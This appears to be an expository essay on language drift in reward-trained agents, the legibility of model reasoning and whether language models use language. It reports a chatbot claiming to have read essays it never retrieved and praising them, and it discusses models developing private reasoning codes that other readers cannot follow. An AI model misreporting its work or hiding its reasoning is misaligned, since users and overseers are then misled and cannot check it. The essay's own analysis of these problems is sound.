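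Lowe and colleagues compared two orders of training in a game with ten words and ten things to name. Agents that first saw examples of some words made sensible choices for the others when they then practised for reward. Agents that first invented a code always learned to solve the task, but when they were later given examples, they ended up using different words for the same thing.

Lowe and colleagues also tested invented languages that were as well organised as the one they wanted the agents to learn. In a larger game, with six properties that each had ten possible values, they gave every value its own word and made new languages by shuffling the words and their order. An agent that learned from 50 of these languages and then studied the target language still needed three times as many examples as one whose teachers had started with the target language. So good structure does not make up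 for having the wrong words, at least with current ways of learning from examples. Lowe and colleagues suggest that an agent could in theory notice what the invented languages have in common and use it to learn the target language faster.

Another reason to begin with imitation is that a pair with no common words may never start to communicate. If the lookout always raises the red flag, the clerk might as well ignore it, and if the clerk ignores the flags, the lookout has no reason to vary them. Neither can do better by changing alone. A few human examples give them common words to start from.

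Starting with imitation is not enough to prevent drift, however. When Lowe and colleagues had agents describe photographs in English, one period of imitation followed by one of practice did much worse than alternating between the two. Each round of practice usually made the agents worse at English for a while, but they improved overall over the rounds.

Lazaridou and colleagues instead kept the two kinds of learning in separate parts of the system. One part learned to write captions from human examples and then stayed fixed. It proposed 20 captions for each picture, and a second part learned from reward which one to use. With the best version, people chose the right picture 86 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a speaker that wrote captions without considering the other picture. When the reward could alter the caption writer itself, people chose correctly only 62 percent of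 the time. Similarly, in *Deal or No Deal?*, the agent that earned the most points with people imitated them and used the reward only to choose among its possible messages.

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined the two on a larger scale. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players make private agreements, which they may break, before all moving at once. Cicero planned how to win but also imitated human moves and messages. Imitating the moves matters too, because a player whose moves make no sense to the others will have trouble finding allies. Cicero is good evidence that an agent can pursue victory and still write like a person. Because it also imitated human messages, it is not evidence that pursuing victory would have taught it to write that way.

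### The penalty for leaving human text

Developers of language models often hold a model near human text by subtracting a penalty from its reward. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[R(x)] − β × D(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a text that the model writes, R(x) is its reward and E is the average over the texts the model is likely to write. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the same texts. It is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours texts that the old one would hardly ever have written. The number β sets how much this matters. *SuperHF* (2023) gives the solution:

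π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal model starts with the probabilities of the reference model and raises them for texts that earn more.

If several codes earn the same reward, the formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same amount. The penalty therefore keeps a model that began with the human code from switching to another, however small β is.

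The KL penalty protects plain language less when another code gets a higher reward. Suppose a plain sentence gets a reward of 0.9 and a strange one gets 1, and the reference model is a million times more likely to write the plain one. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the ideal model is still about 370,000 times more likely to write the plain sentence. At 0.01, it is only about 45 times more likely to write the plain one, and at 0.005, it is almost 500 times more likely to write the strange one.

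The penalty adds a second objective because it measures something that success at the task does not depend on. A reference model learns which texts are likely through next-token prediction, so staying close to it roughly means staying close to what people write. A message can win the game and still incur a large penalty, or lose the game and incur none. J is still one fixed number, as a defender of single rewards could point out, but it includes a standard of good English that came from human writers and that the agent did not discover by pursuing the reward.

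J also differs from a usual reward because the penalty on a text depends on how likely the model was to write it, not just on the text and its results. The penalty rewards both text that is likely under the reference model and some variety. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the penalty, maximising reward makes a model collapse onto a very narrow set of outputs. With the penalty, they argue, training is better understood as updating a belief. The reference model is the starting belief about what to write, and the reward is evidence that changes it. On that view, the reference model already contains the knowledge of language before the reward has any effect.

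In the picture game, such a penalty greatly reduced the damage to the speaker's English and raised people's success from 62 to 69 percent, still below the 78 percent they achieved with a speaker that had only learned to write captions. The penalty also does little about pragmatic drift, since "Mike has a hat" is a likely sentence.

### Reasoning that nobody else has to read

Many recent language models write out their reasoning and then use it to produce an answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, no one but the model needs to understand the reasoning.

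*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in almost exactly this way. Starting from a base model, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in mathematics, programming and logic, and also rewarded the model for marking where its reasoning began and ended. The company deliberately put no constraint on how the model reasoned. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

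DeepSeek used a penalty for moving away from a reference model, with β set to 0.001. (DeepSeek rescales the rewards, so this figure is not comparable with those in the example above.) But it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. After the first replacement, the penalty kept the model close to a recent version of itself rather than to the model that had learned from human text. Small changes that the penalty permitted could therefore add up to a large one.

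For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It also added a reward for consistent language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

If a correct answer earns 1, the total reward would be 1.5 when half the reasoning is in the right language and 2 when all of it is. DeepSeek reports that adding the language reward slightly reduced the model's performance but made its reasoning more readable. The drop suggests that mixing languages helped the model somewhat, though it might also come from the difficulty of training for two things at once. The language reward also covers only part of what makes text readable, because it counts words without checking their meaning, so an agent that wrote "punk" for "child" would still get the full reward for using English.

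The damage to language may be avoidable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it without making the model less accurate.

Mixing two human languages is a mild form of drift, since anyone who reads both can follow the reasoning. It is not always the direct result of a reward. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested several models, including a small one that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. The distilled model reasoned consistently in English and Chinese, but often switched to another language when the question was in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu. In several of the models, switching became more common as the problems got harder. A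 model may fall back on the languages it handles best.

Researchers usually test whether reasoning stays readable within one language by giving it to another model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cuts the reasoning off before the answer and has both other models and the model that wrote it predict its conclusion. If a model could follow its own reasoning but other models could not, it would have something like a private code. The flag game suggests that two copies of a model trained separately for correct answers could develop different private codes, because nothing in the reward makes them choose the same one.

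Roytburg and Sridhar (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a similar test on 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They gave weaker models an incomplete piece and checked whether it helped them finish the task. Reasoning from the most successful models, and from the most efficient ones, helped the least. But a strong model may leave out steps that a weak reader needs, just as a mathematician's notes in ordinary English may be useless to a beginner. The result therefore does not show that rewards made the reasoning unreadable.

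In one direct comparison, training a model only for correct answers made its reasoning slightly harder to read. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compared this training with a method that also takes account of whether other models can follow the reasoning. When a model rated readability, training for correctness alone scored lowest, but only 2.1 points below the original model, on a scale where the other method scored 94.1. So rewarding correct answers does not quickly make a model's English hard for others to understand, at least when the model starts with good English and trains for a limited time.

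All these tests use models as readers, and people may find the same text harder to understand. Felder and Miller (2025) report in *ReTrace* that people understood a model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort from interactive diagrams than from the raw text. Even reasoning in correct English can be too long and convoluted for a person to follow comfortably.

### A learner among people

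Defenders of single rewards can say that these agents drifted because they were talking to the wrong listeners. If the clerk already knows the harbour's code and will not change, that human code becomes the only one of the 27 that gets all three states right and earns the full reward. Of the others, six get two states right, twelve get one right and eight get none. The lookout can also learn the human code easily by trial and error, because each flag she corrects raises her average reward by a third of a point.

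A paperclip machine that buys steel from an English-speaking merchant has reason to learn English and keep using it, but two such machines that dealt only with each other would have no such reason.

Researchers have tried this mostly with substitutes for people. One was the frozen partner in *Deal or No Deal?*. Training with it kept the learner's English largely intact but led to habits that annoyed real people. Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a fixed listener trained on human captions. In most cases, speakers trained with it did at least as well with people as before. When the reward could alter the speaker's caption writer and the penalty was in place, people's success rose from 69 to 75 percent. But a fixed substitute makes its own mistakes, and a learner rewarded for succeeding with it can learn those along with the language.

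People did not supply the reward during training in any of these language games, partly because it would take too many conversations. Lowe and colleagues cite work suggesting that current methods need too much data for an agent to learn from scratch with a human partner. The agents of Kottur and colleagues had only 64 objects to talk about, but they used 1,000 short dialogues for every update and were still settling the meaning of their symbols after about 170 rounds of training. A child could not have that many conversations, and few adults would agree to.

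Cost is a weaker reason to avoid training with human partners when an agent already speaks English. Lewis and colleagues used 4,086 simulated conversations for their reward training, and had paid people 15 cents for each of the original human conversations. At that rate, using human partners throughout the reward training would have cost about $600 before bonuses. Such an experiment could show whether rewards from real people preserve an agent's English, but not whether they could have taught it English.

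Even real people would be less steady than the clerk, because they adapt too. When Lazaridou and colleagues tested messages on people, they mixed messages from different speakers so that nobody could get used to one speaker's habits. A merchant who dealt with the same machine every day might learn that "punk" means "child" and stop noticing. Strangers would be much less likely to understand the word that way, so the learner in this reply probably needs to interact with many people rather than one.

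## The difference between imitating language and using it

A machine that keeps to its neighbours' words might still only be imitating them. An imitator works from

P(words | situation),

the probability that a speaker in that situation would say those words. A user, who chooses words for their meaning and their effect on a listener, picks the words with the highest value of

Σ P(m | words) × U(m), summed over every message m that the listener might take from them,

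where U(m) is how much it would help the speaker's purposes if the listener took the words to mean m. Nothing in this formula requires more than one purpose, so U could simply count paperclips.

Suppose a steel merchant asks the paperclip machine whether a Tuesday delivery will suit, and 80 percent of buyers in such conversations say yes. The machine's warehouse is shut on Tuesdays. An imitator that knows only the conversations will say yes 80 percent of the time, while a language user will say no, because the steel couldn't be delivered. But an imitator that took the warehouse into account would also say no, since that is what buyers with closed warehouses say. In familiar situations, a good enough imitator and a language user choose the same words for different reasons. Their words would differ if the likely ones stopped working, for example because this merchant misunderstood a common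 phrase.

### Six hard cases

| | Does the speaker choose the words for their meaning? | For their effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot that says "hello" and gets a nut | No | Yes |
| Traveller reading from a phrasebook | Yes, a sentence at a time | Yes |
| Actor on stage | No, the playwright did | Only on the audience |
| Child repeating a new word | Partly | Sometimes |
| Chess program that prints "I resign" | No | No, the programmer did |
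| Salesman who says whatever sells | Yes | Yes |

The parrot gets its nut because its speech amuses its owner, and a swear word would amuse him just as much. If the bird said "nut" only when it wanted a nut and "water" only when it wanted water, its owner would be acting on what the words mean, and it would be hard to deny that the bird was using both words.

A traveller who reads a question about the station from a phrasebook knows what the whole sentence means but not which word means "station". She has asked a real question, but she can't understand the answer, so using a sentence requires much less than commanding a language. If the printer had swapped two lines of the phrasebook, she would have asked for a dentist even though she meant to ask for the station.

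An actor who calls for a doctor in a play understands the words but isn't using them to get a doctor. If he falls ill on stage and calls for a doctor in the same words, he is using them, though the audience may not notice the difference. Imitation can also turn into use. A child may put "actually" into every sentence for a week because it sounds grown-up, and later use it to correct her brother, but nobody could say exactly when she changed.

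A chess program prints "I resign" when its estimate of its position falls low enough. The programmer could change the message to "Happy birthday" and the program would run the same way. The game would still end if the players agreed to treat that message as a resignation. People's rules can therefore make an output count as an act even when whatever produced it understood nothing.

The salesman doesn't care whether what he says is true, but he understands it and relies on his customers to understand it too. By the definition, he is using language rather well. A paper quoted in *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs minds* distinguishes formal competence (knowing the rules and regularities of a language) from functional competence (being able to do things with it). The paper includes cajoling, prevaricating and flattering among the things a competent user can do.

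### Intentions and shared practices

The definition doesn't say what it takes to choose words for their meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that someone who means something by an utterance intends the listener to respond in a certain way, partly because the listener recognises that intention. Suppose the paperclip machine wants a merchant to believe it has another supplier. It could leave a rival's crate where he will see it, which works best if he doesn't realise the machine put it there for him to see. It could also tell him, but that works only if he recognises what the machine wants him to believe.

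On Grice's account, a chatbot without such intentions means nothing by its words. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about speech acts, which are acts people perform by speaking, such as asserting, ordering and promising. It argues that speech acts need a causal understanding of other minds, which language models cannot have because they cannot learn causal relations.

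Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that little is required for language to be meaningful. Words get their meanings from social conventions, and even people sometimes say something they don't intend, as when a traveller reads from a misprinted phrasebook. When Anthropic's chatbot Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence is therefore meaningful and true, whatever is going on inside Claude. Stone and Stojnić leave aside whether Claude itself means it, so their argument does not show that Claude is a speaker.

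A stronger objection to Grice is that a two-year-old who shouts "juice" is using the word, though she is probably not thinking about whether her father will recognise her intentions. Grice's criterion may describe skilled adult conversation better than it marks where language begins. An agent with one fixed goal can also meet the criterion, because the intention to be understood can be a subgoal, as it is when the machine tells the merchant about its other supplier.

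Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for meaning in what people do together. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) follows him in contrasting a child, who learns to talk by interacting with people in a shared world, with a bare language model, which only predicts which words are likely to come next. The paper adds that further training on people's preferences does not change this. But it also distinguishes the bare model from the system that contains it, which can do more. Stone and Stojnić cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days and enrolled one of them in a camp it suggested.

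However, if taking part in a practice is enough to make something a speaker, then the chess program is a speaker when it resigns. A follower of Wittgenstein therefore has to say how much of the practice a speaker must be able to join. A person who resigns at chess can usually also offer a draw, complain about the clock and explain afterwards what went wrong.

### The octopus and the coconut

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text never connects its words to things. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) retells their thought experiment, in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly. If the octopus then had to identify a coconut, its expertise would be useless, because it knows only how the word "coconut" is used with other words.

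One answer is that speakers can borrow the connection from others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that we can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because we belong to a community in which the name has a history. A model trained on that community's text might inherit reference in the same way. This may well show that the octopus's word refers to coconuts, but it does not help the octopus find one. A speaker who could not connect any word with any object would be much worse off than someone who has merely never seen a galaxy.

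The octopus's goals don't explain whatever it lacks. Even with a hundred goals, it still would not have seen a coconut, whereas the paperclip machine has only one goal and handles steel every day.

### Purposes and stakes of one's own

Some philosophers think that using language, rather than imitating it, requires a purpose. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites Reto Gubelmann for the view that language models cannot perform speech acts. The argument is that speaking is a kind of action, actions require intentions, and language models have none. By the same reasoning, a tortoise that happened to scratch good advice into the sand would not have advised anyone.

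The argument includes a test. Suppose we ask a chatbot how to hunt deer and its answer is useless. If the chatbot had intentions, we could ask whether it had malfunctioned or had misled us on purpose to protect the deer. When a watch shows the wrong time, it only makes sense to ask whether it has malfunctioned. The argument borrows Kant's distinction between mechanisms, whose purposes come from outside, and organisms, which work to maintain themselves.

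The paperclip machine passes the test. If it gives a merchant the wrong delivery date, an engineer could find out whether its memory is faulty or it is lying to get a better price. The test detects whether a system has a goal, which seems to be what matters for whether it is speaking. The Kantian distinction concerns where the goal came from, in this case the machine's builder, but people also often speak for purposes that others have given them. A soldier who delivers a threat under orders has still delivered a threat, though she may deserve less blame for it than her commander.

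Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". In their view, it has no autonomous agency but can carry out tasks structured by human purposes. Such a system could answer a customer's letter competently without wanting the customer to come back.

Enactive cognitive scientists, who study thinking as something living bodies do, argue that a speaker needs not only a purpose but also a body, participation with others, and precariousness, meaning that things can go badly for it. They point to "algospeak", the altered vocabulary people use to get past automated moderation on social media, such as "unalive" for "kill". People invent these words because they have something to lose if moderation catches them.

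Such pressure clearly shapes language, but a speaker need not be under it to use language. Someone filling in a hotel questionnaire is using language, though they have almost nothing at stake and their body plays little part. The paperclip machine also has something to lose, since a bad bargain would leave it with less steel. An enactivist could reply that the machine merely pursues steel and does not have to keep itself alive by its own activity, a difference that also matters to Jaeger. That would make the machine unlike an organism, but it would still have good reason to choose its words carefully.

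### Whether open dialogue is beyond machines

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that computers can never have general intelligence, because a general intelligence must be able to hold a conversation on an open-ended variety of topics and no computer ever could. In support of the conversation requirement, they pointed out that if intelligence only meant achieving complex goals in complex environments, a worm with 302 neurons that reproduces in a compost heap would count as intelligent. They also thought a general machine would be of little use without language, since even a robot that only moved goods would have to understand a shouted warning.

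For the second claim, they described three hurdles that they called insurmountable:

- Dialogue does not fit any known type of mathematical model. In particular, it lacks the Markov property, by which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.
- Human conversation varies so much that there could never be enough data to train a machine on it.
- Much of what people mean is implicit, and nobody can fully recover it from the words.

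The Markov objection is weaker than it sounds, because we can count the whole conversation so far as the present state. What a buyer commits to by saying "yes" may depend on a question asked ten minutes earlier, but that question is then part of the state. A language model's predictions likewise depend on all the text it has been given. The lack of the Markov property would matter only where the next remark depended on something outside the text, which is the third hurdle.

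For the second hurdle, Landgrebe and Smith assumed that a trained system can handle only inputs similar enough to its data. Language models reply sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before, so either the models can handle less similar inputs too, or "similar enough" covers far more than Landgrebe and Smith expected. Landgrebe and Smith also dismissed recordings of people talking to machines as useless for training, but developers now routinely train chatbots on people's preferences among chatbots' replies.

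In 2019, they wrote that nothing close to the emulation of dialogue had been achieved. Stone and Stojnić examine a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT said it would read them for voice and craft, called one stunning without having retrieved it, and later quoted lines she had not written. The conversation was dreadful, but it worked as a dialogue. ChatGPT answered her questions, drew contrasts, gave causes and responded to her objections, and she took some time to discover that it had not read her essays.

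The prediction has therefore failed as a claim about what machines can emulate. Machines have not fully cleared the third hurdle, however. Landgrebe and Smith's standard was that a person should not have to make extra effort because they are talking to a machine, and Guinzburg had to check whether ChatGPT had done what it said. Stone and Stojnić describe such faults as characteristic of chatbots from around early 2025. A fault rate that changes from year to year does not show that meeting the standard is mathematically impossible. If dialogue is necessary for general intelligence, this removes one reason to think that machines cannot be generally intelligent, although a machine could converse well and still lack something else that general intelligence requires.

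### The case that language models already speak

Piantadosi and Hill reject the octopus argument because it assumes that meaning depends on reference. We understand "justice" and "aphid-sized accordion", though neither has an object we can point to. Even a postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. When people started paying by credit card, the meaning of "payment" changed a little, and the meaning of "stamp" changed with it, without anyone needing to observe a stamp.

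Piantadosi and Hill argue that if meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, nobody can tell what a model means from its training objective, architecture or training data. One has to examine those relations directly. A system trained only to predict words could have the right ones, because people's concepts helped to produce the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a model that learned from text alone and recovered the main geometry of colour space, in which some colours are closer together than others.

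However, relations between words may not fully determine what the words mean. If a learner's whole picture of the world were a mirror image of ours, every sentence about left and right would still fit it. Seeing one labelled hand would correct the mistake. Piantadosi and Hill similarly report that language models can match their concepts to the real world after a few examples that connect words to things. That suggests the octopus is missing less than Bender and Koller thought, though it is still missing something. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also argues that even a theory based on inference needs some interaction with the world, so that seeing a cat can lead someone to say "this is a cat", and hearing it can lead someone else to act.

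Piantadosi and Hill also respond to the claim that language models only parrot text, arguing that a model's words come from rich internal states that represent something, so in one sense the model intends their meaning. They think models probably also plan implicitly to achieve something with a sentence, though less well than people do. They offer less evidence for this planning, and they concede that models lack knowledge of the goals and desires that drive people's use of words.

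In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understood and answered a question about the capital of France. They then argue that mental capacities are connected, so a system that has some of them also has the others, including beliefs and goals.

Cappelen and Dever devote much of their case to arguing that common objections don't show that language models lack minds or understanding. Critics say that a language model is just autocomplete, but Cappelen and Dever point out that something can fit a description without being only that, as Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. Nor does what a thing is made of settle what other properties it has, since a hundred-dollar bill is valuable although it is made of cotton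 and linen. They also say that nobody has shown that text prediction explains everything a model does, and that leaving understanding off the list of things to explain begs the question. Finally, they argue that strange mistakes don't show that a model has no mind. Visitors from a planet where everyone has perfect recall would be wrong to conclude that we have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

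They treat sceptics' criteria similarly. For each supposed requirement, such as a body or a connection between words and things, they argue either that language models meet it or that speakers don't need it, often by pointing to how much human abilities vary. Someone who has lost most bodily sensation, for example, can still talk.

The argument is weakest at its first step, which treats the impression that ChatGPT understands as evidence that it does. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA turned people's statements into questions by simple pattern matching, and users felt that they were talking to a sympathetic listener. If such an impression is enough evidence for ChatGPT, it was at least some evidence for ELIZA. Cappelen and Dever could answer that nobody keeps that impression of ELIZA for long. This is a good answer, but it depends on how a system responds to further questioning,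 so a sceptic can reasonably ask for harder questions.

Researchers disagree about whether language models use language or only imitate it. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Frankish (2023), in *What are Large Language Models Doing?*, finds it equally implausible to affirm or to deny that such models have communicative desires and perform speech acts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are, disagreements that more capable models may not resolve.

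### Promises made for paperclips

Suppose the paperclip machine tells a merchant, "I will pay you on Friday," only to get him to load the lorry. The machine might seem to have promised nothing and only caused him to act.

Landgrebe and Smith mention a distinction, from the philosophers Adolf Reinach and J. L. Austin, between what a promise may lead the listener to do and the obligation and claim it creates for the speaker and listener respectively. The machine's only objective is the lorry, but the same is true of a swindler who never intends to pay, and he still makes a promise. Otherwise he could escape his debts by proving that he had been insincere from the start. A liar likewise asserts what he says, which is why we can accuse him of lying.

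Speaking to earn a score doesn't prevent an agent from making assertions or promises. Cheerful music might get a merchant to lower his price, and so might the news that a rival has lowered hers, but the news works only if he understands it and takes it as a reason. A machine that gets a lower price by telling him this news does so by making an assertion.

This gives the machine a reason to be careful with the truth. Suppose one batch of steel in ten is faulty, and the machine can ask for a refund by complaining. If it complains about every batch, the merchant learns nothing from a complaint, because the chance that the batch is faulty is still 10 percent. If it complains about every faulty batch and one in nine of the sound ones, half its complaints are true. Once the merchant notices the pattern, the machine can expect a refund without an inspection only if most of its complaints are true.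 If an agent always said whatever seemed useful at that moment, its words would gradually lose their meaning. This had begun to happen with the bargaining program that said "Deal" before making a counter-offer.

It is harder to say whether a machine can be held responsible for what it says. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we cannot describe a chatbot's output as speech without ascribing commitments and obligations to someone. He thinks that treating the chatbot as a spokesman for someone else does not solve the problem, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. So either these machines do not speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the claim that chatbots can assert things, but also find the objections to it weighty.

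A fixed goal does not create this difficulty, and may even reduce it. A court could take away the paperclip machine's steel if it failed to pay, which would give the machine a reason to pay. A chatbot with no goals would have nothing to lose. The machine would still break its promise whenever that earned more paperclips, even after the penalty. Some companies treat their contracts in the same way, and people still accept that those companies have signed contracts. This counts against the view that a real promise must rule out such calculations, which would imply that the machine never quite makes one.

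### Two charges that cannot both hold

Critics sometimes say that a machine merely imitates people because it has no goal, and also that the same machine merely manipulates them because it has one fixed goal. The first charge is Sutton's complaint about language models. Both charges cannot be true of the same remark, because a speaker who manipulates someone chooses words for their effect. A system without goals can still mislead people unintentionally, as a stopped clock does.

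Both charges seem to apply to flattering chatbots. Stone and Stojnić think ChatGPT's praise of an unread essay is likely a side effect of training, which selects replies using a model of what human raters prefer. Although this makes the chatbot sound like the salesman, approval was only the training objective, and the finished system may have learned something else, like the agent in the maze. It may have learned, for example, that praise usually follows when someone shares an essay, in which case it is imitating a flatterer. A system that wanted approval would stop praising a writer once it found that the writer despised compliments.

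The charges also call for different remedies. An engineer can answer the first by giving the imitator something to achieve, but the imitator is then open to the second. Someone who makes the second charge accepts that the machine can use language but doesn't trust it. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives everyone a fair price only because it is good for business. Customers who knew his motive might trust him less, but they would still believe that he understood the price list.

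Manipulation also does not require a single goal or an unchanging one. A salesman with several goals that change over time can manipulate his customers as well as a machine with one fixed goal can. A machine whose one permanent goal was that people should believe the truth would have little reason to lie to them, although it might trick someone into looking at evidence he had refused to examine.

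## Tests of whether language models use language

The obvious way to test whether a machine uses language is to talk to it. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether people could tell them from humans in an exchange of written messages. Language models now produce such human-sounding text that researchers have had to look for other tests.

### Why passing for human is not enough

Passing a test of conversation changes the odds that a machine uses language, as opposed to only imitating it, as follows:

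odds after = odds before × P(pass | it uses language) / P(pass | it only imitates).

Suppose the odds that a test-taker uses language are even before the test, and that a language user passes 95 percent of the time. If the only known imitators are as crude as ELIZA and pass 5 percent of the time, a pass raises the odds to 19 to 1. If imitators also pass 95 percent of the time, the odds stay even. A pass therefore becomes weaker evidence of language use as next-token prediction improves. Failing is not decisive either, since a foreign visitor might fail because of odd phrasing, and a chatbot would fail at once if it truthfully said it was a chatbot.

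Looking inside a model can reveal differences that its conversation hides. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated

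J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

which is the average effect that a small change in h at one layer has on the numbers in the final layer, at the same point in the text or any later one. They averaged over a thousand different texts. The model's own last step turns the final numbers into a score for every word, so applying that step to J × h gives a list of words that the model is disposed to say.

The researchers then suppressed the ten most active of these patterns at each point in the text, across a range of layers, but spared the words the model was about to say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, and someone making small talk with it might not notice anything wrong. But at the most severe setting, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and it wrote worse summaries and sonnets than a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When it continued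 ordinary documents, some of its predictions became generic and no longer reflected details such as the historical setting of a speech.

In another experiment, researchers swapped a model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This shows that a model can write fluently in a language while misidentifying it. It does not show that the model's Spanish was mere imitation, because people also speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

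A more useful test looks for something that a language user does and a crude imitator has no need to do. Four such signs are measurable:

- *Planning what to say.* A speaker can decide where a sentence is going and choose words that lead there.
- *Fitting words to a listener.* A speaker can use a short name once a listener knows what it refers to.
- *Speaking for a purpose.* A speaker chooses words to bring something about, and changes them if they seem unlikely to work.
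- *Learning from communication.* A speaker gets better at talking by finding out which words succeed.

### Planning a rhyme

A poet can improvise a line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise, because language models produce text one piece at a time. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

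To trace how the model chose its words, the researchers built a substitute for parts of it out of 30 million features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them made the model write towards "habit" instead. When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 percent of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and they say that the cases they highlight are ones where their method worked.

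In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model's internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Finding such a representation is not enough to show planning. They point out that if a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, someone could probably predict its later outputs from its internal state, although it would not be planning anything.

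Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case of both. They gave a model a first line about a soldier marching into the night. The pattern for "fight" was active when the model started the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped that pattern for the one for "light", the line ended with "the morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, finds this kind of evidence fairly clear-cut. He also replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and reports this in a collection of commentaries that Anthropic invited (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

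Hanna and Ameisen also tested shorter plans in Qwen-3 models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Making the features for the planned word five times as strong made models much better at the "an" cases they had been getting wrong.

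Training on next-token prediction favors planning like this, even though it scores only one token at a time. Suppose the next word is "a" four times out of five and "an" otherwise. A model that didn't plan the noun might give "an" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 2.3 bits whenever "an" came next, while a model that had already selected "accountant" would have almost no loss.

Researchers disagree about how far ahead open models plan when they write rhymes. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal numbers for first lines with one rhyme and for first lines with another, then added this difference at a single point near the end of a new first line. This reliably changed the rhyme of the second line and could also change the words before it. For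 example, one model wrote about "a golden light" instead of joy that "will sing". The researchers also took second lines that the models had written without this interference, removed the last word and hid the first line. All the models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had been chosen to lead to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with 1 billion parameters plan.

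Hanna and Ameisen found that even large Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead in couplets, although they often identified a rhyme early. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he added a word's features there, that word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. He also replaced everything the model had stored at the line break with what it stored for a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

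These results may conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues tried intervening at both the line break and the last word before it, and used whichever worked better. Changing what a model has stored about that last word could change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan ahead, because it would still use that information when it picks the rhyme. A changed rhyme is therefore weak evidence of planning, and changes to the words leading up to it are better evidence. Jacopin also doesn't claim to have refuted the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is much larger than any model he tested.

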